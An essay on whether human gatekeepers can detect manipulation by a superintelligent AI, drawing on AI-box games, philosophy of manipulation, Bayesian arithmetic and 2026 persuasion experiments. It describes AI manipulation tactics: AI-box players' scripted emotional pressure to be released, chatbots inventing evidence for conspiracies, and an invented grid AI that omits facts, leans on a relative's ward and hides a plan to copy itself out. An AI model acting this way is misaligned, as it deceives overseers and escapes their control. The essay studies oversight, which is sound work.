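# Can people detect manipulation by a superintelligent AI?

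## What problem does the gatekeeper face, and what counts as manipulation?

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including argument and social influence. Anyone who builds one will need people to talk to it and decide how much of its advice to follow. Writers on AI safety call such a person a gatekeeper. The term comes from a game about keeping a superintelligence locked up, but it also covers an official deciding whether to follow an AI's advice in a pandemic, or an engineer deciding whether to approve a successor system that the AI has designed. The AI's advice may be right, but the AI may also be manipulating the gatekeeper, who may not be able to tell.

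The gatekeeper is one person listening to one speaker who knows more, argues better and has probably foreseen the objections. The decision may be hard or impossible to reverse. The gatekeeper has to judge the argument with their own reasoning, which is what manipulation attacks, and unlike a patient who doubts a surgeon, they can't ask another expert. To be useful, they must also sometimes say yes. Refusing everything would be safe in the narrow sense that the AI could never manipulate them into agreeing, but it would also mean rejecting every true warning and every working cure, which would leave little point in building the AI.

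### The AI-box experiment

In the early 2000s, a common answer to worries about dangerous AI was to run it on sealed hardware, with a text channel to its programmers as the only way out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk, thought this would fail because a mind so much better than ours could use the text channel to persuade them to let it out. People told him they could just say no. In 2002 he turned the dispute into a game, the AI-box experiment. He would play the AI, a doubter would play the gatekeeper, and the two would type to each other in a private chat for at least two hours. If the doubter had not let him out by the end, Yudkowsky would pay.

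He played Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20, and both let him out. He later played three more games for far higher stakes. He won one and lost two, then stopped playing.

The rules, which Yudkowsky wrote down after the second game, give the gatekeeper most of the advantages. The AI player can't offer real money or make real threats. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release the AI doesn't count, because the release has to be voluntary. The gatekeeper may resist with logic, with illogic or by dropping out of character, and only has to keep talking until the time is up. But the gatekeeper has no independent source of information and can't get help from friends. If the gatekeeper tests the AI's cancer cure, the AI player announces the result. If the gatekeeper asks to read the source code, the AI player decides what it contains, on the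 grounds that a sufficiently advanced AI could rewrite its code and fake how its thoughts appear. Afterwards, neither player may reveal what they said unless both agree. Yudkowsky wanted the secrecy because onlookers who read a winning argument would say it could never have worked on them.

Others have since replayed the game, with mixed results. lessdazed, a member of the online forum LessWrong, ran a series in which gatekeepers stated their intentions beforehand, and the AI stayed in the box in the first trial. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported two victories in September 2013, one as gatekeeper and one as the AI against a player called SoundLogic. Tuxedage advised future AI players to write a script, control the pace, leave the gatekeeper no time to think, and look for an emotional appeal that works on that particular person. After receiving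 many more challenges, Tuxedage accepted the two highest bids and lost both games, one of them after two and a half hours and about 13,000 words.

Most of these conversations remain secret, but *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) describes one game and includes its log, published with the gatekeeper's consent, although the two players had to reconstruct part of it from memory. pinkgothic played a friendly AI that desperately wanted to leave its confinement. Before they began, the gatekeeper put his chance of losing at 0%, since he meant to keep the AI in by any means, but he lost. pinkgothic thought afterwards that the gatekeeper had become so immersed in his role that he found it hard to step out of it.

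The losers' accounts bear more directly on detection than the score does. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, from early 2024, Datawitch writes that she had thought it impossible to lose to someone of roughly equal ability. The game lasted about four hours, which she compared to a marathon, and afterward part of her still couldn't believe she had given in. When SoundLogic was asked later whether the decision to release the AI still seemed right, the answer was no, and SoundLogic added that the lapse had lasted long enough that "phase" seemed a better word. A gatekeeper who held out in another game, in early 2013, wrote that the opponent had targeted a weakness the gatekeeper knew well but had never expected to matter.

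Every gatekeeper knew from the rules that the AI player wanted to get out and was free to lie. If detecting manipulation means knowing that somebody is trying to manipulate you, they had all detected it before the first message, and some opened the box anyway. The games mostly test whether people can resist manipulation, which is a separate ability from noticing it.

Yudkowsky himself calls the results of these games strictly anecdotal. Because the transcripts are secret, outsiders can't rule out that a gatekeeper took a bribe, or gave in to draw attention to AI risk. Most people expect to win as gatekeeper, and those who do have little reason to write it up, so nobody knows how many games have been played or can compute a meaningful success rate. The gatekeepers were volunteers, some motivated by certainty and others by curiosity, and they knew that nothing terrible would happen if they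 let the AI out. Money seems to have mattered, since Yudkowsky's two defeats came in games with large stakes, as did Tuxedage's next two. The gatekeeper who lost the third of Yudkowsky's games said that he had intended to be indifferent to the money, and that he still thought boxing was a useful precaution.

The game is too easy for the gatekeeper in other ways. It lasts two hours, while a real gatekeeper would do the job every day for years. The persuader is a human amateur, and even human experts are no longer the most persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four preregistered experiments in which people chatted by text with a human persuader or an AI, without knowing which, and the AIs were more persuasive. None of this measures what a superintelligence could do. But games like pinkgothic's, whose gatekeeper put the chance of being persuaded at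 0%, support fairly well the modest claim that being unable to imagine an argument that would move you is poor evidence that none exists.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Without the transcripts, we can't tell whether the winning AI players manipulated anyone or just had good arguments, and even with them the answer would depend on how we define manipulation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), by a group largely from Google DeepMind, offers a definition made for AI systems. It treats persuasion as any influence on belief or action that a person could in principle resist, and divides it into rational persuasion and manipulation. An AI's output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to convince people by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative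 if it is likely to convince them by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. Manipulation includes deception, which plants false beliefs, but it can also occur without them, for example when an AI plays on someone's grief.

A usable distinction for a gatekeeper is between rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion influences listeners through reasons and evidence they can inspect and reject. Manipulation influences them by getting around or degrading their reasoning, with or without false statements.

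The words "can inspect" matter a great deal when the speaker is a superintelligence. In a note to one of their tables, El-Sayed and colleagues say that arguing in technical language the listener can't follow is no longer rational persuasion and comes closer to manipulation in disguise. So a sound proof far beyond the gatekeeper's understanding can't rationally persuade the gatekeeper of its conclusion, at least not by itself, and a gatekeeper who accepts it is trusting the speaker.

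Real conversations also mix the two. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the distinction is hard to sustain in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites good medical evidence for exercise and shames the client about their body in the same session. Shlomo Cohen takes a more radical view in a 2025 book, which Robert Noggle describes in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026). Cohen argues that manipulation has no set of necessary and sufficient conditions, only features that an influence has to a greater or lesser degree, with no clear boundary where manipulation starts. If Cohen is right, whoever designs a yes-or-no alarm for manipulation has to choose where to set the threshold.

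### Disputes that change what there is to detect

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) says it does. The paper defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting their weaknesses. Influence is covert if its targets are unaware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was influencing them. Taken strictly, this definition settles a good part of the detection question, because if a listener spots the influence in time, it was only attempted manipulation.

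The standard objection is that manipulation is often open. Noggle's encyclopedia entry lists nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, where the target usually knows what is going on. Some philosophers therefore count pressure short of coercion as manipulation, alongside trickery. Susser and colleagues reply that an open guilt trip is usually a covert one that failed, and that once people know of an influence they can take it into account like any other. The box games seem to conflict with that second claim, since the gatekeepers knew of the attempt and some still gave way. Susser and colleagues could answer that these players knew the aim but missed the strategy. That seems fair, but a gatekeeper would then have to notice which sentence is influencing them as it happens, which is much harder than knowing that the AI wants something. If open pressure also counts as manipulation, even noticing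 it may not protect them.

A second dispute is whether manipulation requires intent, and machines make it more pressing. Noggle imagines an algorithm that tries out variations of a website and keeps whichever ones raise sales or votes. It could easily settle on tricks that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them, though nobody did and the algorithm may have no intentions. One could conclude that manipulation never required intent, or that this isn't manipulation. Pepp and colleagues, whose 2022 proposal Noggle discusses, take a middle position and say that technologies manipulate in a looser sense of the word. Michael Klenk defines manipulation by carelessness rather than a plan to mislead. On his view, a manipulator uses whatever method works and doesn't care whether it shows the listener any real reasons.

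Klenk's version suits the gatekeeper best because it doesn't require intent. If an AI steers the gatekeeper into a disastrous approval, the harm is the same whether the AI planned it or had merely learned that certain phrasings get approval. Detection is also simpler when it doesn't involve establishing what the AI intended. Intent still matters after detection, because an AI with a plan has a reason to try another route once the gatekeeper catches it, while an AI acting on a habit from training may not.

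The remaining dispute is whether manipulation is wrong because of its process or its outcome. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish the two, holding that manipulation always harms the process, because it damages the person's autonomy or the integrity of their thinking, while persuasion of either kind, manipulative or not, can have a harmful outcome. In their example of a harmless process with a harmful outcome, someone is persuaded by good arguments to give a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. A harmful process can also have a good outcome. A surgeon who cites a 90% survival rate, because patients shy away from a 10% death rate, may be steering them towards the operation that is best for them.

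A gatekeeper cares about the outcome but can't see it until after the decision, when it may be too late to matter. Before then, the gatekeeper can examine only the process of persuasion. Even perfect detection of manipulation is therefore of limited use, because an AI can make a manipulative appeal for a true conclusion, and acting on its conclusion can be unsafe even if it made no such appeal.

### Four things a detector might look for

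"Manipulation" covers several things that leave different traces. A person or program trying to detect it might look for a false statement, a misleading selection of true ones, an appeal that bypasses reasoning, or a hidden aim. Each can occur without the other three, as an invented conversation shows.

Ines runs a city's electricity grid and has to decide whether to give an AI direct control of the switches. The AI has told her that it wants control in order to reduce blackouts. Suppose for now that this is its only aim. She asks how many blackouts it caused during the trial, and it says "None." It actually caused two, but it misread a log. Its answer is an honest mistake. If the AI had known about the two blackouts, the same answer would have been deception.

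Ines asks the AI how it copes with storms. It answers, "In March I had the hospital back on in four minutes, faster than any crew on record." Every word is true, but the AI leaves out the April storm, when it took a full day to reconnect two districts that a crew could have reached in an hour. Ines now believes something false about how the AI handles storms.

She says she wants to sleep on it. The AI tells her, correctly, that the chance of a serious failure tonight is one in a hundred thousand and that waiting has almost no downside. Then it adds, "But I want you to sign now, so picture your father's ward with the lights out." The AI hasn't lied or withheld anything, and it has said what it is trying to do, but it is using the image to outweigh the probability it just gave her.

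Suppose instead that the AI answers all of this accurately and fully, leaves her father out of it, and even mentions that the switching computers have a link to the outside world. The case for giving it control is sound, and Ines can check each step. But she doesn't know that the AI wants control so that it can use that link to copy itself somewhere beyond her reach. She has all the facts about the grid, and studying it further wouldn't reveal the plan, though one might still call the AI's silence about the plan another omission.

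Whether this last version counts as manipulation depends on the definition. Noggle quotes Radim Belohrad's view that manipulators always project intentions other than their real ones, which would plainly make this manipulation. It may well not be manipulation under the definition of El-Sayed and colleagues, since Ines got relevant facts and sound reasons. The label hardly matters to her, because she loses the most in this version.

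Detecting each of the four kinds of manipulation takes different evidence. Ines needs the trial logs to catch the false statement, and she needs to know that there was a storm in April to catch the misleading selection. The appeal to her father is visible in the text, but someone has to judge how it affected her thinking, and she may be the worst placed to do so. The hidden aim is a fact about the AI and may leave no trace in what it writes. An AI that knows which kind of manipulation its gatekeeper is watching for can use another.

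## How much does a convincing argument prove when the speaker argues better than the listener?

Suppose Ines has looked for all four kinds of manipulation and found none. She has followed the AI's argument for letting it run the switches, found no flaw in it, and been convinced. Before they talked, she thought there was a 5% chance that handing over control would be safe. How much should she raise that estimate now?

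Ines can only judge an argument by how good it seems to her, and a skilled enough speaker can make a bad argument seem good. So she also has to ask how likely the AI would have been to convince her to hand over control if doing so were dangerous.

### The arithmetic

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, shows how much this matters. Call the probability Ines gave the claim beforehand p (her prior). Let a be the chance that the AI convinces her if the claim is true, and b the chance that it convinces her if the claim is false. Once she finds herself convinced, her new probability (the posterior) should be

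p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

The top of the fraction is the chance that the claim is true and the AI convinces her of it. The bottom is that chance plus the chance that the claim is false and the AI convinces her anyway.

If an AI convinces a listener 90% of the time whether or not it is right, being convinced gives her no evidence that a claim is true. Suppose it makes 1,000 claims, each with a 5% prior probability of being true, so about 50 are true and 950 are false. It convinces her of 45 true claims and 855 false ones, so 5% of the claims she accepts are true, the same as the prior. If false claims convince her only 30% of the time, she still accepts 45 true claims but only 285 false ones, and the probability that a claim she accepts is true rises to about 14%.

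How much a convincing argument should change her confidence depends on the likelihood ratio, a divided by b. It is 1 for the first AI and 3 for the second. Her prior odds are 1 to 19, so she would need a ratio of 19 to reach even odds. An AI that convinces her of 90% of true claims would then have to convince her of fewer than 5% of false ones. For her to be 95% sure, it could convince her of only about one false claim in 400. If false claims convince her more often than true ones, perhaps because the AI can tailor them to what she wants to hear, finding an argument convincing should make her less confident in its conclusion.

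In practice Ines doesn't know b. Suppose she thinks the AI is equally likely to be either of these two speakers. Then b averages 60% and her posterior is about 7%, so an even chance of facing the more skilled manipulator removes most of what she would have gained. Asking for more arguments doesn't help much either, because a second convincing argument adds nothing to the first if the AI could have produced it whether or not the claim was true.

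The only evidence this calculation counts is that Ines is convinced. If she reads the trial logs herself, what she finds is further evidence with its own likelihood ratio.

### Epistemic learned helplessness

One response is to stop being persuaded by clever arguments at all. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defends a version of this in Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, named after the psychological term for giving up after repeated failure. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, whose *Ages in Chaos* rewrites ancient history, and found him so obviously right that he could barely be bothered to look for rebuttals. Then he read the rebuttals and found them obviously right too. The replies to the rebuttals changed his mind again, and he kept switching sides for several more rounds.

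Alexander got out of this by reading other cranks. Several were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another. For example, one traced the story of Noah's Flood to the sinking of Atlantis, and another to a shift in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He now accepts what professors of archaeology believe, and if someone offers him a brilliant argument against it, he agrees that it makes sense but doesn't change his mind. His reason is Bayesian. If false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, he can't judge an argument by how convincing it sounds, so he should stick with his prior.

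Reading several cranks was a good test of b. If five incompatible theories all convince you, at least four of them are false, so b is high for you in that field, even if you don't know which theory is right or whether any of them is. Ines could try a similar test by asking the AI to argue for and against the handover in separate sessions. If both arguments convince her, her conviction is weak evidence for either side. If only one does, she still can't conclude much, because a superintelligence could deliberately argue badly for the side it opposes.

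Alexander applies the policy only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and otherwise mostly trusts his own reasoning. He thinks most people should be more guarded, because politicians, crooked businessmen and smooth-talking lovers could argue them into anything. Anyone arguing with a superintelligence would be in that position on nearly every subject.

### Learning from people who know more

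If we ignored everyone who could out-argue us, we would learn very little. Alexander partly concedes this when he says that people who never develop learned helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or Velikovskians, but are also the only ones who can discover that a basic, unquestioned belief is wrong. A gatekeeper who followed this policy would likewise miss a true warning that sounded strange.

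But a speaker's cleverness alone doesn't bring the likelihood ratio down to 1. A physics teacher could probably talk a class into a false law of motion, but teachers rarely try, and the students might discover the error in the laboratory. Alexander himself still learns from professors who know far more than he does, relying on their standing in the field rather than trying to judge their arguments.

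In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) explains how this kind of reliance can be reasonable. He considers a novice who hears two experts disagree and can't become an expert before having to choose between them. The novice can't tell whether much of what they say is true, and so can't justify the choice by checking the premises and seeing that they support the conclusion. But the novice may still have indirect grounds for thinking that one expert knows more. If one answers every point and the other leaves several unanswered, that is some evidence about who has mastered the subject, even to a listener who can't judge the answers. Goldman lists four more sources of evidence: whether other experts agree, how qualified third parties rate the two, what interests or biases each has, and how often each has been right before.

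Most of these would help a gatekeeper less than they help Goldman's novice. We are assuming that a superintelligence is skilled in debate, and Goldman warns that well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are. The gatekeeper also hears only one speaker, so it has no rival to compare that speaker with.

Goldman uses the same likelihood ratio to show that a second person's agreement may add no evidence. Suppose a follower believes whatever his guru believes. He would agree whether the guru was right or wrong, so his agreement adds no evidence, and neither would that of a thousand more followers. The same is true of a follower who adopts the guru's opinions only 40% of the time, if he adopts true and false ones at the same rate. Two copies of one AI that agree with each other could easily be in this position. A second opinion counts only to the extent that its holder would have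 noticed a mistake the first speaker missed.

An expert's interests can strongly affect what they conclude. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader can look up who paid for a drug study, but an AI's aims may be hidden. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero asks what a novice should do when every available expert may be biased or have interests that differ from the novice's. He calls this situation strategic expertise, and a gatekeeper faces an extreme version of it.

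Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because a claim that only experts can judge today can be easy for anyone to check later. Few people could work out now whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. An expert who keeps getting such things right must have some way of knowing them. Track records are good evidence of competence, so a gatekeeper could use one to establish that an AI understands power grids. They are weaker evidence of honesty, because an AI with a hidden aim could answer a thousand checkable questions correctly and lie about the one that mattered to it. If that lie leads to an irreversible decision, the gatekeeper will learn the truth too late.

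In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Neil Levy (2024) doubts that Goldman's criteria help people judge even human experts. He argues that a well-prepared debater will outshine a real expert every time unless the expert also debates well. To know whether scientists agree for good reasons or merely follow one another, you need to know how much deference is normal in their field, and that itself takes expertise. Levy concludes that people can use the criteria only to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones. If he is right, Goldman's methods can help a gatekeeper who starts with a trustworthy source, such as a set of instruments or a group of human engineers, but not one whose only source is the AI.

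### Is this just dogmatism?

A gatekeeper who hears a seemingly flawless argument and doesn't budge looks very much like a dogmatist. Saul Kripke first presented a paradox about this kind of dogmatism in a 1972 lecture in Cambridge, according to *The Toxin and the Dogmatist* (Beddor, 2019). If I know that something is true, then any evidence against it must be misleading. I should disregard evidence that I know to be misleading. So once I know something, I can disregard all future evidence against it. Each step looks fine, but the conclusion would let people ignore every argument against what they know.

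The usual reply is Gilbert Harman's point that new evidence can destroy knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* entry illustrates the problem with a parked car. Suppose I know that my car is in the parking lot. It follows that if my reliable colleague Doug reports seeing it towed, his report is misleading. But once Doug tells me this, I no longer know that the car is there, so I can't use that knowledge to dismiss his report.

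Harman's reply doesn't cover every case. If I know that a coin is fair, a run of heads may be too weak to destroy that knowledge, but ignoring the run completely would still be dogmatic. Kripke also noticed that a quick-thinking dogmatist could avoid evidence against something they know before encountering it, while they still know that thing.

The likelihood-ratio argument starts from the speaker, whereas the dogmatist's starts from the claim. Ines reasons, "This AI would probably have convinced me either way." She doesn't have to assume that its claim is false, and her probability stays at 5%. The dogmatist reasons, "I know that releasing this AI is dangerous, so any argument for release must be misleading," and would go to zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar case, in which an auditor expects to receive a biased list of facts and ignores it when it comes. That is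 reasonable because the auditor knows how somebody put the list together. Ines can still change her mind if she gets evidence that the AI couldn't have produced equally well for a false claim.

Kripke's other dogmatist, who avoids the evidence, is harder to tell apart from a sensible gatekeeper, who may refuse to hear the AI's argument because they expect to be talked into a mistake. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that looking at more evidence before deciding is the best policy when doing so has almost no downside, and Beddor argues that it is irrational even to intend to avoid counterevidence. But Good's proof assumes that people will weigh the evidence correctly. The players who lost the AI-box games had all decided beforehand to keep the AI in, and what they heard changed their decision. If listening may damage the judgment you need afterwards, it has a downside, and refusing can be rational.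 A gatekeeper who refuses also misses anything true the AI had to say.

### Applying it evenly

A policy of ignoring convincing arguments seems to require ignoring the argument for the policy. It also leaves open where the prior came from. Alexander says people who naturally follow this policy refuse to believe anything that sounds weird, but that in some circles "astrology doesn't work" sounds weird. Such a rule protects whatever a person happened to believe first. People are also likely to apply it mainly to conclusions they dislike.

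The Bayesian argument is a few lines of arithmetic that anyone can check, so nobody has to accept it because it sounds good. It applies only to a particular speaker, listener and subject, and only to the extent that false claims would have been just as convincing.

A more serious problem is that Ines may discount the AI's arguments unevenly. To avoid this, she has to decide how much to discount them before she knows which conclusions they support, and apply the same discount when the AI argues that she should keep control herself or agrees with something she already believes. If she was 80% sure that a transformer needed replacing and the AI gives her a convincing argument that it does, she should still be 80% sure, which few people would find natural.

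I see no full answer to the worry about priors, though. A gatekeeper who has worked with an AI for a year will have formed many opinions partly by talking to it, so sticking with their priors means sticking with views the AI helped to shape.

### Measuring the truth advantage

The truth advantage is how much more persuasive people and machines are when they are right. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, measured it for current AI systems in four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned each of them to a chatbot instructed to argue either for the theory or against it. In three of the four experiments, the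 instructions for both sides allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so arguing against them nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. Belief in the conspiracy rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against it. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance. The unmodified GPT-4o promoted conspiracies just as readily and about as effectively.

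| AI | Change in belief when it argued for the conspiracy | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, unmodified | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The participants' impressions of the AI wouldn't have helped them either. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5 for strength when it promoted the conspiracy and 3.84 when it debunked it. They also found the promoting AI more collaborative and said it gave them more new information. Trust in AI rose in both groups, but more among people the AI had argued towards a conspiracy, even though the consent form had told everyone that the information might be inaccurate. Costello and colleagues suggest that some of this may be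 a response to flattery, since participants had chosen theories they found partly credible and the promoting AI took their side. Still, finding the conversation good and informative was, if anything, a slight sign that the AI was promoting the conspiracy.

Arguing for the truth produced more large shifts in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against the conspiracy moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. If only shifts that large count as "being convinced", the likelihood ratio is about 2.3, which would raise Ines's probability from 5% to roughly 11%. I would treat this result with caution because the researchers looked for the difference after seeing the data, and because participants started at 55 on average, which left more room to move down than up. Small shifts were more common when the AI promoted the conspiracy,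 so the truth's advantage depends on how large a shift counts as being convinced.

The difference was clearer in what people were willing to say publicly. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote mock social media posts before and after talking to the AI. After debunking conversations, the share who would post against the conspiracy rose by 22 percentage points. After conversations promoting it, the share who would post in favour rose by about 9 points at most, which could have been chance. People may apply a stricter standard to what they say publicly than to what they believe privately. If so, a gatekeeper who has to defend a decision publicly might be harder to mislead, though nobody in this experiment had to post anything.

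In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. When it argued for the conspiracies, 5.9% of its claims were false, compared with 22.8% for the unmodified model, and its effect on belief fell by almost two thirds. It remained about as good at debunking. Some of the improvement came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the AI failed to promote the theory, often arguing against it instead. When it did promote the theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect, partly by arranging true facts misleadingly.

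Correction also worked. After the first experiment, the researchers told the people who had heard the case for a conspiracy that the AI might have misled them, and gave them a second conversation in which another AI rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. That is encouraging, but the correcting AI had the whole earlier conversation and the first AI's instructions, which showed who had been lying and why. A gatekeeper would need help from someone with that knowledge before making a decision.

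### What this implies for a superintelligence

These results come from conversations, typically five to ten minutes long, about theories on which both sides have had years to refine their arguments. They don't show how people would judge a superintelligence's claims about an unfamiliar technology, but they do suggest that a speaker doesn't need to be superintelligent to bring the truth advantage close to zero.

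In the table, the newer models Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 moved belief by about 20 points on average both toward the truth and toward falsehood, compared with 12 or 13 for GPT-4o. Both kinds of persuasion seem to have improved together, though the comparison is rough because the experiments recruited different people and the newer models wrote much more. These results don't show that greater capability helps the truth more than falsehood. It could in principle, because a better speaker can find clearer explanations and stronger real evidence, which exist mainly for true claims.

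If that continued, the likelihood ratio would approach 1 even if true claims always stayed easier to argue for, because success rates can't exceed 100%. An AI that convinced Ines of 99% of true claims and 90% of false ones would be nine percentage points more successful with true claims, yet being convinced should raise her probability that a claim is true only from 5% to about 5.5%.

If the truth advantage is zero, finding an AI's claims convincing gives you no new reason to believe or doubt them, though you may already have had good reason to believe them. An honest AI can still be useful. Costello and colleagues chose at random which side the AI argued for, so that they could measure how well listeners tell true from false without the effect of any preference the AI might have for arguing the truth. That preference can be strong. GPT-5.2, an additional model in the fourth experiment, mostly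 argued against the conspiracies even when told to promote them, and belief in them fell by 14 points. If Ines knew that her AI behaved like this, the mere fact that it was arguing for the handover would be good evidence that the handover was safe. But she would have to learn how it behaves from something other than how convincing it was.

The AI could still persuade her with evidence other than its arguments. She could ask it to predict how long each repair will take, then have it run one district for a month while her crews keep the power to override it. If the AI doesn't understand the grid, it will find accurate predictions much harder to produce than a convincing argument. But accurate predictions would tell her little about what it plans to do once the crews are no longer there to override it.

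## Can a speaker manipulate using only true statements?

False statements are the easiest kind of manipulation to check for, so Ines might hire a fact-checker to review everything the AI tells her. The fact-checker would pass the AI's statement about reconnecting the hospital in March because it is true. Ines inferred from it that the AI copes well with storms in general, but the AI never said that, so the fact-checker has no false statement to flag.

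The AI did this by selective disclosure, which means choosing which true facts to tell, and how to order and frame them, to produce a particular belief. Every explanation leaves something out, so an omission alone is not a sign of manipulation. To detect manipulation, the fact-checker would have to know what the AI omitted and whether it would have changed Ines's mind. Accuracy doesn't make a speaker harmless either, since GPT-4o could still promote conspiracy theories when told to use only accurate arguments.

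### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that a biased speaker can influence a listener to the speaker's advantage even when the listener knows about the bias and corrects for it perfectly. In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, while the judge only wants the right verdict. Both initially think there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge convicts if guilt seems at least as likely as innocence, so without further evidence she acquits.

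The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. The law requires him to report the full result, and the judge knows which investigation he chose. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions of only the 30% of defendants who are guilty, but he can get more convictions with a less accurate one. The investigation that gets him the most convictions always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, but also points to guilt for three in seven innocent defendants.

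Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The investigation gives a "guilty" result for all 30 and for 30 of the 70 innocent defendants. A judge who sees this result puts the chance of guilt at 30 in 60, or 50%, which is just enough to convict. She acquits the other 40 defendants, who are certainly innocent. She convicts 60 people even though she knows that only 30 of the 100 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible.

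The prosecutor can't win convictions in more than 60% of cases. A rational judge's beliefs after the investigation must average to her belief before it, and here they do, since 60% × 50% + 40% × 0% = 30%. If she convicts only when her belief in guilt is at least 50%, he can get at most 30/50, or 60%. The limit is the prior divided by the belief needed to act, as long as the prior is the smaller of the two. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that no other form of communication gives the speaker more, even if he can lie freely, provided the listener understands his strategy.

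This is partly good news for gatekeepers. If Ines starts out 5% sure and will hand over control only when she is 95% sure, even the most skilled speaker could get her approval in only about 5.3% of the cases she might face. A strict standard also forces the speaker to provide better evidence. If the judge could commit to convicting only when she is at least 90% sure of guilt, the prosecutor's best investigation would convict about 33 people, 30 of them guilty, and the judge would be right about 97% of the time.

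Whether the prosecutor manipulated the judge depends on the definition. Kamenica and Gentzkow refer to a sender's intent of "manipulating her action". But the prosecutor exploited no bias and misrepresented nothing, so by El-Sayed and colleagues' definition this looks like rational persuasion. It also isn't manipulation by Susser and colleagues' definition, because nothing about it is covert. Klenk might well call it manipulation, since the prosecutor chose the investigation for its effect on the verdict and didn't care how much it revealed. If manipulation has to bypass or degrade the listener's reasoning, he didn't manipulate her, because he shaped the evidence in his favor without interfering with how she reasoned about it.

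The investigation does not help the judge decide more cases correctly. If she had acquitted everyone, she would have been right in 70 cases out of 100. With the investigation, she convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones, so she is again right in 70 cases, but she also sends 30 innocent people to prison. Under the stricter definitions, a perfect detector would have found no manipulation.

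Ines could face the same problem if she let the AI design its own trial. It could propose a quiet month in a new district, which a safe system would always pass and a dangerous one often would. Every log would be genuine. She would be protected only if she knew how often a dangerous system passes. If she wrongly believed that none could, a single pass would make her certain the AI was safe. The limit of prior over threshold doesn't apply to a listener who misjudges the test. If the prosecutor ordered a test that always returned "guilty", a judge who took every result at face value would convict all 100 defendants.

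Reasoning about two possibilities, guilty and innocent, is also much easier than reasoning about everything a superintelligence might do. The economist Karthik Tadepalli applied the model to persuasive AI in *Bayesian persuasion* and expected that listing the possible states of the world would be practically impossible in most cases.

### Reading silence as bad news

An older result is far more favourable to the listener. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) and a paper by Sanford Grossman from the same year describe conditions under which a speaker gains nothing by withholding information. Economists call this unravelling.

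Suppose independent inspectors have given the AI a signed certificate with a safety score from 1 to 5, and Ines thinks each score is equally likely. The AI wants her to think it's as safe as possible. It can show her the certificate or withhold it, but it can't forge one. If it shows her nothing, she might guess the average, 3. But then an AI with a 4 or a 5 would show its certificate, so a missing one means 3 or less, which averages 2. An AI with a 3 would then show its certificate too. That leaves 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so an AI with a 2 would also show its certificate. Ines can therefore read a missing certificate as a 1, so she always learns the score.

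She can treat vague answers the same way. If the AI truthfully says that its score is "at least 2", she should assume that it is exactly 2, because an AI with a score of 3 would have said "at least 3".

For this to work, Ines must be able to check whatever the AI discloses. Otherwise, an AI with a 1 could claim a 5. She must also know what it could have disclosed, since she can't hold a missing certificate against it if she has never heard of the inspection. And she must know what the AI wants, because that determines which facts it would rather hide. If its real aim is to copy itself through the link in the switching computers, assuming the worst about its record in storms won't help her.

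A gatekeeper can meet the first condition for some claims. Ines's crews can keep their own copies of the trial logs, but they can't keep a similar record of the AI's intentions or of a technology that only the AI understands.

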